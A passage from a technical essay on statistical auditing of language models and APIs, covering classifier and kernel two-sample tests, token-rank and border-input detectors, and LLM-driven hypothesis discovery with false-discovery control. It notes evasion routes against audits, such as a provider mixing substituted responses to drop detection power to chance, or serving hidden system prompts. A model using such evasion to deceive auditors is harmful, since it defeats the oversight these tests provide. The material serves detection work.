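Closely related models are harder to tell apart, and these are the ones that auditors usually compare. Sun and colleagues' classifier was 59.8% accurate on four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, where guessing would give 25%. However, it is much easier to distinguish a model before all of its chat training from the same model afterward, and the classifier was 96.8% accurate on those two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

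Models that differ only by narrow fine-tuning are harder to tell apart. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 1,200 mathematics problems using LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. They collected answers to 799 general prompts from the original models and from versions with the addition at seven strengths, from 5% to 100%. On average, simple classifiers distinguished the altered Llama models from the original with 58% to 60% accuracy, and the altered Qwen models with 68% to 70%, depending on which text features they used. By the power formula, a test would need between about 35 and 220 held-out responses to detect such differences 80% of the time. Each comparison also required about 1,280 responses to train the classifiers.

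A classifier can separate models even when nobody intended them to differ. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with the same architecture and training data, changing one setting at a time, and found that classifiers could tell their outputs apart even when only the random seed differed. As a control, a developer can run the same fine-tuning twice with different seeds and check how well a classifier separates the results. If it separates the two runs about as well as it separates the fine-tuned model from the original, the accuracy is weak evidence that the training data taught the model anything in particular.

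The choice of prompts matters at least as much as the choice of classifier. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize eight models from eight different families, then tested it on new kinds of prompts. It was 95.3% accurate on requests for arguments or advice, but only 35.9% accurate on requests to rewrite a passage, where the models have less freedom. Prompts can also reveal differences that are hard to detect in ordinary text. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes an earlier system, IRIS, that compared companies serving the same model. A general text classifier couldn't distinguish the companies by their ordinary prose, but responses to requests for random coin flips and digits distinguished 14 of 15 pairs.

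### Shortcuts and leakage

A classifier uses whatever separates the training data, and the easiest cues are often length and formatting. Modarres and colleagues trained some classifiers on 25 counts and ratios, such as the number of words, headings and commas. For the models fine-tuned on mathematics, these classifiers averaged 59.3% accuracy for Llama and 68.4% for Qwen. The best of the other feature groups, which recorded the words themselves, averaged 60.2% and 70.5%. So an auditor who saw only an accuracy of 60% couldn't tell whether the model's advice or its use of bullet points had changed.

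The auditor can train a second classifier on length and formatting alone and check whether the full classifier does clearly better on the same held-out responses. If it doesn't, the auditor has no evidence that anything else changed. The auditor can also try to remove these cues. When Sun and colleagues asked four smaller models for answers of at most 100 words, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text reduced it to 91.4%. Modarres and colleagues cut the beginnings and ends of responses and removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation. This lowered the accuracy of their eight-model classifier from 81.4% to 67.0%, and paraphrasing the responses first lowered it to 55.9%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But these methods can also remove the behavior the auditor wants to find. A paraphrase might tone down flattery, and a model asked for 100 words might leave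 out the harmful part of its advice.

Another problem is leakage, which occurs when responses to the same prompt appear in both the training and held-out data. Those responses share a topic, and a classifier can usually recognize a topic much more easily than a model's style. Suppose two identical models each answer a different set of 100 prompts, ten times per prompt. If the auditor splits the responses at random, the classifier can learn which topics go with which model and score close to 100% on the held-out responses.

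Leakage can also hide a real difference. When each model answers every prompt once, a held-out answer must come from the other model if one answer to the same prompt is already in the training set. A classifier that relies on topic will therefore attribute the held-out answer to the wrong model. With 80% of the responses in the training set, its accuracy could be as low as 10%.

The auditor can avoid both errors by giving the two models the same prompts and splitting the data by prompt, as Modarres and colleagues did. Testing the classifier on a different collection of prompts is a stronger check. Sun and colleagues did this with the four smaller models and four collections, and their classifiers were still 88% to 99% accurate.

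Even with a proper split, the binomial distribution can be wrong if held-out responses to the same prompt resemble each other. A permutation test can account for this by swapping the model labels of related responses together. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning by how often they answer Bangla exam questions in English. Each model answered each question nine times, and the test swapped the two models' labels for all the answers to a question at once.

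The auditor needs the same care when adjusting responses for their prompt. Modarres and colleagues turned each response into a list of numbers and subtracted the average for all the models' responses to that prompt. On one prompt set, this raised the accuracy of the eight-model classifier that used these numbers from 50.5% to 74.9%, because it removed much of what the responses had in common. But with only two models and one response from each, each adjusted list is the negative of the other. A linear classifier with its boundary at zero will then get both right or both wrong, so the auditor should count prompts, not responses, as the sample size.

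### How much a classifier explains

Lopez-Paz and Oquab argue that a classifier also helps to explain how two samples differ. An auditor can read the responses that the classifier attributes most confidently. This is a good way to find typical cases, but it doesn't show which property the classifier uses. If these responses all open with "Certainly!", contain numbered lists and agree with the user, the classifier might be using any of these. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the first token alone was enough to tell five chat models apart with about 50% accuracy. The auditor still has to propose a property and test it on fresh responses.

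Feature weights are more specific. A simple linear classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy. The phrases with the largest weights included "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. When the change is in the use of a particular word, as with OpenAI's goblins, such a list could reveal it directly. But a large weight on "certainly" could reflect eagerness to please or just a habit of opening sentences that way. A behavior such as flattery can also take so many forms that no single phrase gets a large weight. The more accurate neural classifier has no such list, because its weights do not correspond to words. To describe the models' styles, Sun and colleagues asked a language model to compare pairs of responses.

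Lopez-Paz and Oquab also point out that accuracy is easy to understand, because it is the percentage of responses that the classifier attributes to the correct model. But it depends on the classifier as well as on the models. Sun and colleagues' accuracy on the same five chat models was 90.8% instead of 97.1% when they used an older text-embedding model. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much a difference matters. A classifier can distinguish a fine-tuned model from the original with 100% accuracy if the change is a new greeting in every answer, but might reach only 51.5% if the change is harmful advice in 3% of answers.

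An accuracy of 60% means that some property is 20 percentage points more common in one model's responses than in the other's. The classifier can check any new response for that property, but the auditor has no written description of it.

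## Measuring the distance between two models with a kernel

A kernel test measures how far apart two sets of responses are, usually without training anything first. Its kernel $k(y, y')$ scores how similar two responses are. If two models respond identically, a response resembles the other model's responses as much, on average, as its own model's. If they differ, responses from the same model tend to be more alike. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures this gap. Its square is

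$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are independent responses from the first model, and $z$ and $z'$ are independent responses from the second. To estimate it, the auditor replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of sampled responses, leaving out pairs that match a response with itself. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

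Suppose two models each answer the question "What is 6 × 7?" three times:

- Original model: "It is 42", "It equals 42", "It is 48"
- Fine-tuned model: "That is 42", "That makes 42", "That is 49"

If the kernel counts the positions where two responses have the same word, the three pairs of original responses score 2, 2 and 1, for an average of 5/3. The three pairs of fine-tuned responses have the same scores and average. The nine mixed pairs score 8 in total, for an average of 8/9. The estimate is therefore 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 8/9, or about 1.56.

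There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six responses are labeled as the original model's. Only the true labeling and the one that swaps the two models give a distance this large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. With three responses per model, this test can never reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, however different the models are.

### What the kernel counts as a difference

Every kernel corresponds to a list of features, numbers $\phi(y)$ that describe a response, such that $k(y,y')$ is the dot product of $\phi(y)$ and $\phi(y')$. The MMD is the distance between the two models' average features. Changes that leave these averages alone therefore don't count as differences. Gao and colleagues discuss four kernels, which give quite different results on the six responses above:

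| Kernel | Score for a pair of responses | Estimated squared MMD |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1 if they are identical, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| All-substrings | Number of word sequences they share, of any length | 2 |
| Hamming | Number of positions with the same word | 1.56 |
| Pass or fail | 1 if both are correct, otherwise 0 | −0.22 |

With the pass-or-fail kernel, the true squared MMD is $(p-q)^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two models' rates of correct answers. Both models were right two times out of three, so this kernel gives no evidence of a difference. The estimate is negative because it is unbiased. If the true value is zero, some estimates must be negative for the average to be zero. An auditor who cares only about accuracy might want this kernel, but it can't detect a change in tone.

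The one-hot and all-substrings kernels are universal, meaning the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The Hamming kernel is not universal, because its average features are the frequencies of each word at each position. Suppose one model answers "very good" half the time and "not bad" the other half, while another answers "very bad" and "not good" equally often. Both models use each word equally often at each position, so the Hamming MMD is zero even though their answers have opposite meanings.

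A universal kernel can still have very little power in practice. The one-hot kernel gives a nonzero score only when two responses are exactly the same. If each prompt has a million equally likely responses, and the auditor collects 10 from each model for each of 25 prompts, there are 4,750 pairs of responses to the same prompt. The chance that even one pair matches is about 0.5%, so the estimate will almost certainly be zero, whether or not the models differ. The Hamming kernel also counts partial matches, so every pair of responses can contribute some evidence, but it isn't guaranteed to detect every difference given enough samples.

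### Detecting altered Llama models

Gao and colleagues tested these kernels on models they had altered in known ways. Each prompt set contained 25 passages of 100 characters from Wikipedia, in five languages, and the models continued each passage for up to 50 tokens. The full kernel scored only pairs of responses to the same prompt. The reference was always the full-precision model. Most of the alternatives were quantized, meaning their weights were stored at lower precision to save memory. Others had a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens that lets a provider recognize text from its own model.

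The Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% with an average of 10 responses per prompt, or 250 per model. It generally needed fewer samples than the one-hot kernel, the all-substrings kernel or two classical tests, and it handled longer responses best. A kernel based on edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into another) was less powerful. This may be because its score shrank exponentially with each edit, so most pairs of long responses counted as almost completely different.

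The median hides large differences between models. The table gives the Hamming test's power at the 5% significance level, along with the false alarms from comparing each model with itself.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
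| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B | 47% | 99% | 36% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75% | 63% | 24% | 6% |

The Hamming test was also weak at distinguishing 16-bit weights (fp16) from 32-bit weights. Its power rose slowly with more responses, while other tests eventually reached 100% power. This suggests that rounding to 16 bits changes the responses but barely affects word frequencies at each position.

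In the fine-tuning experiment mentioned earlier, the test used continuations of Wikipedia passages to detect that a model had been trained on code, even though the training used only 1,000 examples and a very small learning rate. Power rose sooner when the training data also came from Wikipedia, but the result on code is more interesting for an auditor because it suggests that even light fine-tuning is hard to confine to its intended subject. This could also be a problem for methods that try to remove one piece of knowledge from a model and leave the rest unchanged.

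In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each a particular company's service for one of four Llama models. Because 16-bit weights are a common and accepted choice, they used a composite null hypothesis and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. They also had to compare characters, since companies often return text without its division into tokens, and this reduced the test's power. The test flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than $1. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, while every endpoint from Azure and Together AI passed. (Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI.)

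The MMD also gives a rough idea of how large a deviation is. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B had a squared distance of 0.03 from the published weights, about the same as the distance between Llama-3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a large distance doesn't imply a worse model. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. In one comparison, the MMD was large even though both versions failed almost every problem, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense such as long rows of exclamation marks.

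### Missed changes and honest differences

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found lower power when they used the Hamming test to detect quantization in smaller models. Power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is what an auditor would get by rejecting at random. These results are partly consistent with Gao and colleagues' own results for 8-bit weights, which include powers of 8% for Llama-3.1 8B and 6% for Gemma-2 9B. An auditor therefore can't assume that the median of 77.4% applies to a particular model and change.

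A provider can also hide a substitution by mixing the two models' responses. Cai and colleagues tried this with 70-billion-parameter Llama models, whose 8-bit versions the test normally detects. When only 20% of the responses came from the 8-bit version, power fell to about 5%. The definition of MMD explains why. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of responses comes from a different distribution $Q$ and the rest from the original $P$, the average features move only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way from $P$ to $Q$, so

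$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P,\,(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q\big) = \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q).$$

If only 20% of a model's responses differ from the original's, the squared distance is 4% of its full size. When the models are nearly the same, the noise in the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of responses, so the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many. By the same formula, if a fine-tuned model gives harmful advice in 3% of its answers and otherwise writes like the original, the squared distance is less than 0.1% of what it would be if every answer were harmful. A test based on a classifier's accuracy also needs a number of held-out responses that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of responses that differ.

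Honest providers may also fail the test. Cai and colleagues point out that the MMD between two deployments of the same model can be quite large, even when the provider is reputable. They also sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the models, always taking the most probable token, and the outputs never matched exactly. They attribute the mismatches to nondeterministic hardware and differences in serving software. A rejection on its own is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

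Classifiers did no better at detecting quantization. Cai and colleagues trained them on 10,000 responses per model version, and their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7% for every model, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama at 8 bits. Gao and colleagues' kernel test detected that kind of change every time with 250 responses per model. The experiments used different prompts and temperatures, so the comparison isn't exact. One likely reason for the gap is that the kernel test compares repeated responses to the same prompt, while the classifier has to find a pattern that holds across thousands of prompts, which quantization may not produce.

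### More sensitive detectors and the access they need

An auditor who can run the reference model locally has more information than the text alone. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use the reference model's token probabilities to score each response. For each prompt, the auditor does the following:

1. Collect one response from the service and many from the reference model, typically 100.
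2. Find each token's rank in the reference model's predictions, where 1 is the most probable token, and average the logarithms of the ranks over the response.
3. Compute the share of reference responses that score lower than the service's response, breaking ties at random.

If the models are the same, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. The standard Cramér–von Mises test checks whether they are. With a fixed number of queries to the service, this test had more power than the Hamming test in all the researchers' comparisons, which covered quantization, fine-tuning, hidden jailbreaking instructions and replacement by another model. It also works with ordinary prompts, each sent once, so a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognize the audit and answer with the genuine model. However, it reduces each response to a single number and can miss changes that don't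 affect that number's distribution.

If the provider also shares the random seed it used to pick tokens, the auditor can check the output almost token by token. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when an honest provider and a verifier used the same seed. Their method almost perfectly separated 4-bit models from honestly served ones using 300 tokens. For open-weight models, an auditor can do without the seed by requesting the most probable token at every step.

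Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the first output token, and they get their sensitivity from the choice of prompt. They look for border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by $\delta$ and the temperature is $\tau$, the probability of picking the higher-scoring one (ignoring all other tokens) is

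$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/\tau}}.$$

A tie gives a probability of 50%. Suppose a small change to the weights then opens a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises only to 50.25%, and detecting the change would take a very large number of samples. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few samples are enough.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. Rounding and nondeterministic hardware make exact ties fairly common, although in theory they should be rare. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later checks whether three new answers to each are consistent with the recorded ones. Hourly checks cost $2.20 per year, and the method ranked a changed model above an unchanged one 90% of the time, compared with 61% for Gao and colleagues'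 test on the same budget. For models fine-tuned for a single step, it did so 87% of the time.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different one. The method needs no access to the weights, but it needs answers from before the change, so an auditor can't use it to check whether the endpoint was serving the right model to begin with. A one-token answer to a meaningless prompt also gives an auditor almost no information about how the model's behavior has changed.

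### Learning the kernel from data

Instead of choosing a kernel by hand, the auditor can train one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, start from the approximate power of an MMD test with $n$ samples from each distribution:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma} - \frac{r}{\sqrt n\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $r$ is the rejection threshold for $n$ times the estimated squared MMD, and $\sigma$ measures how much the estimate varies when the distributions differ. In large samples the first term dominates, so the best kernel is the one with the highest ratio $\mathrm{MMD}^2/\sigma$. A large distance is not enough, because a kernel can give a large distance that also varies a lot from sample to sample.

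Liu and colleagues use a neural network to turn each sample into features and apply a simple kernel to those features. They multiply this kernel by a second simple kernel that compares the samples directly, so that with enough data the test can detect any difference, even if the network trains badly. They train the network on one part of the data to maximize the estimated ratio, then run a permutation test on the rest.

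The classifier two-sample test is a special case. Take a trained classifier $f$ that gives positive scores to responses it attributes to the first model, and define

$$k(y,y') = \tfrac14\,\mathbf 1\{f(y)>0\}\,\mathbf 1\{f(y')>0\}.$$

The only feature is then ½ for responses with a positive score, which the classifier attributes to the first model, and 0 for the others. The MMD is half the difference between the shares of the two models' responses that score positive, which equals how far the classifier's accuracy is from ½. Using $k(y,y') = f(y)f(y')$ instead gives a test that compares the two models' average scores, so a confident guess counts for more than a doubtful one.

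A classifier test can be seen as a kernel test that uses a single feature and chooses that feature to classify well, which is not quite the same as maximizing power. Liu and colleagues varied these choices separately on four benchmarks: two artificial datasets, particle-physics data and images of handwritten digits. Average power was 55% for the accuracy test, 66% for the test on average scores and 76% for the full learned kernel. They explain that a classifier fixes its whole decision rule during training, whereas a learned kernel fixes only the features, and the test data then determine which combination of them differs most. None of the benchmarks contained text, so the gains may differ for language models.

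### Making a kernel test readable

An auditor can't tell from an MMD of 0.03 what changed, but can learn more from the witness function, which is part of the same calculation. For each possible response $y$, the function takes its average similarity to the first model's responses and subtracts its average similarity to the second's. The result is high for responses typical of the first model and low for those typical of the second.

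For the Hamming kernel, the witness function is a sum of differences in word frequency, one for each position. In the earlier example, "It" in first position contributes +1 and "That" contributes −1, because one model always starts with "It" and the other with "That". "Is" and "42" contribute nothing, since both models use them equally often. A list of these contributions makes the main difference easy to see. But with 50 positions and Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the list would have about 6.4 million entries, and adding one word at the start of a response would shift every later word to a new position.

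Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power*, point out two limitations of witness functions. People can't plot them for data with many dimensions, and their peaks are not necessarily the best places to test for a difference, because the data may also vary a lot there. Their mean embedding (ME) test instead looks for a few points, called test locations, where the difference is large compared with the noise. With a single location $v$, the auditor pairs up the samples and computes $d_i = k(y_i, v) - k(z_i, v)$ for each pair. The test statistic is

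$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n\,\bar d^{\,2}}{s^2},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of the differences and $s^2$ is their variance. The auditor moves $v$ around to maximize this statistic on half the data, then computes it again on the other half. Under the null hypothesis, the second value approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the test doesn't need permutations. The location $v$ is a point in the same space as the data, and the auditor can inspect it.

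Jitkrittum and colleagues tried this on papers from NIPS, a machine learning conference. They sorted the papers into four subjects by title keywords and represented each paper by weights for 2,000 randomly selected nouns. A test location was therefore like an imaginary paper, with a weight for each noun. Lopez-Paz and Oquab later ran a classifier test on the same problems, using a small neural network. The table gives the share of trials in which each test rejected the null hypothesis.

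| Subjects compared | Papers per group in the test | ME, optimized location | ME, random location | MMD | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference with itself | 215 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Bayesian inference and deep learning | 216 | 95.4% | 3.4% | 90.6% | 100% |
| Bayesian inference and learning theory | 138 | 99.0% | 77.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayesian inference and neuroscience | 394 | 100% | 30.0% | 95.2% | 100% |
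| Learning theory and deep learning | 149 | 95.6% | 5.2% | 87.6% | 100% |
| Learning theory and neuroscience | 146 | 96.0% | 57.2% | 100% | 100% |

Even with only one readable location, the optimized ME test had more power than the full MMD test in three of the five real comparisons, and its average power was slightly higher. The classifier detected every difference, so these comparisons may be too easy to rank the best methods. The ME test had much less power with random locations, which suggests that most of its power comes from searching for a good location.

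To interpret the locations, the researchers counted how often each word had one of the five largest weights across 500 trials. For Bayesian inference and neuroscience, the top seven word stems were "spike", "markov", "cortex", "dropout", "recurr", "iii" and "gibb". "Markov" and "gibb" (from Gibbs sampling) belong to Bayesian inference, and "spike" and "cortex" to neuroscience. "Dropout" and "recurr" sound more like terms from artificial neural networks, possibly because "neural" was one of the keywords for neuroscience. "Iii" is probably a numeral. The words with the smallest weights, such as "rhino" and "impostor", had no obvious connection to either subject.

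This description is informative but limited. The ranking ignored the signs of the weights, so the list doesn't show which group uses a word more, and the p-value applies to the whole location rather than to any single word. The locations are readable only because each dimension stands for a word. If the auditor represented responses with a neural network's features, as most modern tests do, a location would be a list of numbers with no obvious meaning. Two models answering the same prompts also write about mostly the same subjects, so single words are less likely to distinguish them than to distinguish two fields of research.

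In *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) try to explain tests that use neural features. They score each sample's influence by how much the test statistic falls when they remove it. In a check with simple shapes, one group contained only squares, while the other contained 40 squares and 160 ellipses. Most ellipses had positive scores, and most squares in the mixed group had negative scores. The researchers also trace the statistic back to regions of each image. An auditor could score responses the same way and read the highest-scoring ones, but would still have to work out what they have in common.

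Another solution is to choose features that people can already read. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) compares models by the tools they choose. Each of 20 tasks offers the model several equally suitable tools, such as three ways of creating a calendar event. The kernel scores 1 if two responses make the same choice on the same task and 0 otherwise. This is the one-hot kernel again, but each task has only about four to six possible outcomes, so identical responses are common and the kernel no longer lacks power. With 50 responses per task, the test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and raised no false alarms when comparing models with themselves. Gao and colleagues' test achieved the same result.

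The tests differed more when Wang and colleagues added a system prompt, as many providers do without telling users. They tried three system prompts on five models without changing the weights. Gao and colleagues' test rejected in 10 of 15 cases, the rank-based test in 8 and AgentProv in 1. Gao and colleagues' test rejected for three of the five models even when the system prompt was a single space. These rejections are false alarms only if the question is whether the weights are the same. A test of strict equality is right to reject, because a system prompt changes what users receive.

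AgentProv's squared distance is a sum over tasks of the squared differences in how often the models make each choice. After a rejection, the auditor can see which tasks contributed most and find results such as "the new model uses Outlook in 60% of these requests, up from 20%". This breakdown doesn't separately control false alarms, so the auditor should check any particular difference on new responses. The test requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison and a service that supports tools. It can't detect changes that don't affect tool choices, so a fine-tuned model that flattered every user but picked the same tools would pass.

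## Describing a difference in words and checking the description

An auditor can check a natural-language hypothesis such as "praises the user" only if they can decide whether it fits a particular response. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore require each hypothesis to be a predicate, a phrase that is true or false of a single text. "Praises the user" meets this requirement, but "is more varied" does not, because only a set of responses can be varied.

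Let $T(h,y)$ be the certainty, from 0 to 1, that hypothesis $h$ is true of response $y$. The validity of the hypothesis is the difference between the two models' averages:

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[T(h,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[T(h,y)],$$

where $Q$ is the fine-tuned model and $P$ the original. If the fine-tuned model opens with praise in 12% of its responses and the original in 4%, the validity is 0.08. When $T$ is always 0 or 1, this is the same quantity $Q(A)-P(A)$ that determines a classifier's accuracy, with $A$ as the set of responses that fit the sentence. A hypothesis is therefore a classifier that people can read.

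To measure $T$, Zhong and colleagues asked three crowdworkers how certain they were and averaged the answers. This is too expensive for routine use, so most systems use a judge, a language model that decides whether the hypothesis fits.

A valid hypothesis can still be irrelevant to the user's question. If someone asks how the style of high-scoring essays differs from that of low-scoring ones, "achieves higher scores" has a validity of 1 but doesn't describe style. Zhong and colleagues therefore also graded each hypothesis for relevance to the user's goal. Hypotheses were relevant 31% more often when the instructions for writing them included the goal.

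### Proposing first, then validating

The usual design comes from Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. One language model, the proposer, reads a few samples and writes candidate hypotheses. A second model checks each candidate on many more samples. The 2022 system worked as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups of texts, and use it to find samples that are typical of their group.
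2. Give GPT-3 five samples from each group and have it complete the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1 …". Repeat with other samples to get 60 hypotheses.
3. For each hypothesis, draw 400 random pairs with one text from each group, and have the second model decide which text fits better.
4. Rank the hypotheses by how often that decision identifies the correct group, and keep the top five.

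The first step uses a test that people can't interpret to help write one they can. If only 12% of a model's responses contain praise, a random sample of five will contain none about half the time, leaving the proposer with no praise to describe.

On 54 datasets that people had already described, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without the checking step produced a description close to the human one 7% of the time. The full system, which added checking and used a larger GPT-3 trained for the task, did so 76% of the time.

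The 2022 system ranked hypotheses but did not test them for significance. The 2023 version added a t-test and kept only hypotheses with p-values of at most 0.001. It ran this test on the half of the data that the proposer's samples came from, and reserved the other half for human evaluators.

### Methods for comparing language models

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) adapted this design to chat models. Its hypotheses, called vibes, are axes with two ends, such as "formal" and "friendly". GPT-4o reads both models' answers to five prompts at a time and lists axes on which they differ. Two cheaper models then judge which answer in each pair is higher on each axis. For a vibe to be kept, the judges must agree with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average score, counting 1 for one model, −1 for the other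 and 0 for a tie, must also be at least 0.05 from zero.

VibeCheck then trains a simple classifier on the vibe scores and finds the pairs that the classifier attributes to the wrong models. GPT-4o reads those pairs and proposes new axes. In a comparison of Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, going from one round to three raised the classifier's accuracy from 69% to 80%. The remaining errors give a rough idea of how much of the difference the axes don't yet describe.

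The 0.05 cutoff isn't a significance test. If the models don't differ on a vibe, its average score over 400 pairs with no ties has a standard deviation of 0.05, so it would be more than 0.05 from zero about a third of the time. Dunlap and colleagues also acknowledge that running VibeCheck again can give different vibes.

Kempf and colleagues replaced VibeCheck's batches with clustering:

1. For each prompt, a language model lists the differences between the two responses.
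2. The system replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" become the same text, and groups similar differences together.
3. A language model summarizes each group as one hypothesis.
4. The system restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to whichever model the listed differences mostly pointed to. If neither model accounts for at least 65% of them, it discards the group.

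The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognizable things, such as a topic or a punctuation mark. The autoencoder belongs to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, which reads the responses of the two models being compared, so the auditor doesn't need access to those two models' weights. The method finds the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of responses. This difference is the feature's validity score. A language model then describes the features in words, and the judge has to check these descriptions because they can be wrong even when the feature is informative.

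In earlier work, Llama received only the responses. Kempf and colleagues also gave it the prompts, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

Other methods look for features inside the compared models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a feature that seems exclusive to the fine-tuned model may exist in both models but be represented differently in each. It recommends treating such features as hypotheses too.

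Pope and colleagues built significance testing into the whole procedure. They first group prompts on similar subjects into contexts. In each context, GPT-5 reads about 20 responses from each model and writes a hypothesis of at most 100 words about how they differ. A cheaper model, the judge, then receives the hypothesis and one held-out response with its prompt, but not the name of the model that wrote it. The judge scores which model wrote the response, from 0 (certainly the second) to 100 (certainly the first). After 80 to 400 scores, depending on the experiment, a one-sided Mann–Whitney test checks whether the first model's responses rank higher. The procedure costs about nine cents per hypothesis.

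A proposer that works through many contexts separately tends to find the same obvious difference repeatedly. The pipeline therefore gives it a summary of the themes already covered and an instruction to look for others. This slightly weakens the hypotheses. In a comparison of a Llama model with a version trained on another model's reasoning, 117 of 135 hypotheses passed with this instruction and 124 without it. The average AUC was 0.70 with the instruction and 0.76 without it.

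All these methods use a fixed prompt set, but the diffing agents built by Google DeepMind's interpretability team write their own prompts. An agent starts from one seed prompt, such as a request for a haiku, and has ten turns. In each turn it can request up to five responses per prompt from both models, look for a pattern and choose prompts that might break it. The team instructs it to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to report what the difference is and when it occurs. For each pair of models, the team runs 50 agents with different seed prompts.

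An agent can follow up a hint that a fixed prompt set would contain only once, which should help with rare behaviors. But the same agent proposes and validates differences, without a formal test. If all five responses from one model show some property and none of the other model's five do, a permutation test gives a p-value of 2/252, or 0.8%, but this doesn't account for how many other properties the agent could have noticed. When the team had agents compare a model with itself, the agents reported few false differences. The team expects that using separate agents for proposing and validating would substantially reduce that number.

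### Controlling false discoveries

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often language models report patterns that aren't there. Their systems searched one model at a time for patterns, such as dishes for which the model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. They estimated that 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false for methods that relied on a language model's judgment without a statistical test.

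The false discovery rate is the expected share of false claims among those a procedure accepts. Pope and colleagues limit it to 5% with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\times 0.05,$$

then accepts the hypotheses with ranks 1 to $i$. For example, suppose an auditor tests five hypotheses:

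| Rank | Hypothesis | p-value | Limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Praises the user | 0.003 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | Gives shorter answers | 0.021 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | Asks follow-up questions | 0.029 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | Uses metaphors | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | Mentions dogs | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The hypothesis at rank 3 is the last one whose p-value is within its limit, so the auditor accepts the first three. These include "gives shorter answers", even though its p-value is just above its own limit. If all five hypotheses were false, an average of 5 × 0.029 = 0.145 of them would have p-values of 0.029 or less. Three do, so the estimated share of false claims among those three is 0.145/3, or 4.8%. Testing each hypothesis separately at 5% would have accepted four. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false claim, would have accepted only the first.

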